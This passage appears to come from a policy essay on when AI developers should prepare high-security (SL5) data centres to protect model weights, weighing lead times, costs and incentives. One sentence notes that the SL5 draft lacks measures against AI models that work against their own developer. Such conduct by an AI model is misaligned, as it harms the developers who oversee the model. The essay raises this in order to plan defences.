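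Vetting is also hard to speed up. AI can search records and compare answers, but people still have to sit through interviews, and the law still limits what an employer may investigate.

AI also speeds up the growth of capability, so a shorter lead time can still leave a developer worse off. Suppose that, in the main example, AI cuts the building time from twelve months to six and the doubling time from four months to two. Testing and deciding take as long as before, so the total delay is ten months. That is five doublings instead of four, so the trigger has to fire at 3 percent of the threshold instead of 6.

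The effect is far worse for a three-year data centre. If AI cuts six months of design and software work to one, the total delay falls only from 40 months to 35. At a doubling time of two months, that is 17.5 doublings instead of 10.

At the current pace, a leading company would release three or four frontier models during even a six-month activation of SL5. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that puts the median gap between a leading company's frontier releases at 49 days so far this year. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, calls a sudden jump in biological capabilities plausible within six to twelve months and warns that defences take longer to scale up.

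### The case against preparing early

Money spent protecting a closed model's weights may be wasted if open-weight models reach the same capability within months, because anyone could then download an equivalent model and a thief would gain little from stealing the closed one. Thiergart replied in 2025 that isolating AI systems also protects them from sabotage. When two countries are about equally advanced in AI and AI does much of the research, each has a strong reason to disrupt the other's systems. Her argument is persuasive for the few companies at the frontier, but less so for those behind them.

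Preparation is also not always cheap. To activate SL5 within six months, a company must already have a shielded building with secure chips installed. This is affordable because the company can run the site as an ordinary data centre until it activates SL5, so it pays only the difference in cost between a normal building and a shielded one. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that including security from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later.

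The Carnegie Endowment estimates that opening a 100-megawatt US site a year late would cost more than $500 million over the site's life, or over 5 percent of its value. Suppose that closing the site for a year to rebuild it would cost about the same, and that building it to the higher standard from the start would add $100 million. The extra spending would pay for itself if the chance of a rebuild were above one in five. Nobody has published the cost of the shielding, but a feasibility study like Nevo's could estimate it.

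Designs also go out of date. One of Anthropic's two research projects began in April as "provable inference", a way of proving that an output came from a particular model. By October, Anthropic had decided this approach was too narrow and renamed the project "inference verification". The SL5 standard is likely to change too. Its first draft has no measures aimed specifically at AI models that work against their own developer, and its rules for secure rooms come from a government standard that may need updating for AI.

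A company can limit the loss by first preparing what will stay useful under any design, such as land, electricity, thick walls and vetted staff. It can leave the software until later, because AI can help write it quickly. Chips are harder to time, because manufacturers need years of notice and the next generation may make the current one obsolete.

Finally, none of these goals is binding. The SL5 Task Force has no authority over AI companies, and Anthropic can change its roadmap at any time. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) calls for the federal government to treat the security of these companies as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to them. According to Faisal, Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require AI companies to do more.

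Thiergart has suggested rewards instead, such as cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules for companies that reach a certain security level. The Carnegie Endowment's findings suggest that companies would value a faster grid connection more than cheaper electricity. The offer would also come while they are still planning the building and can include the shielding without delaying the opening.
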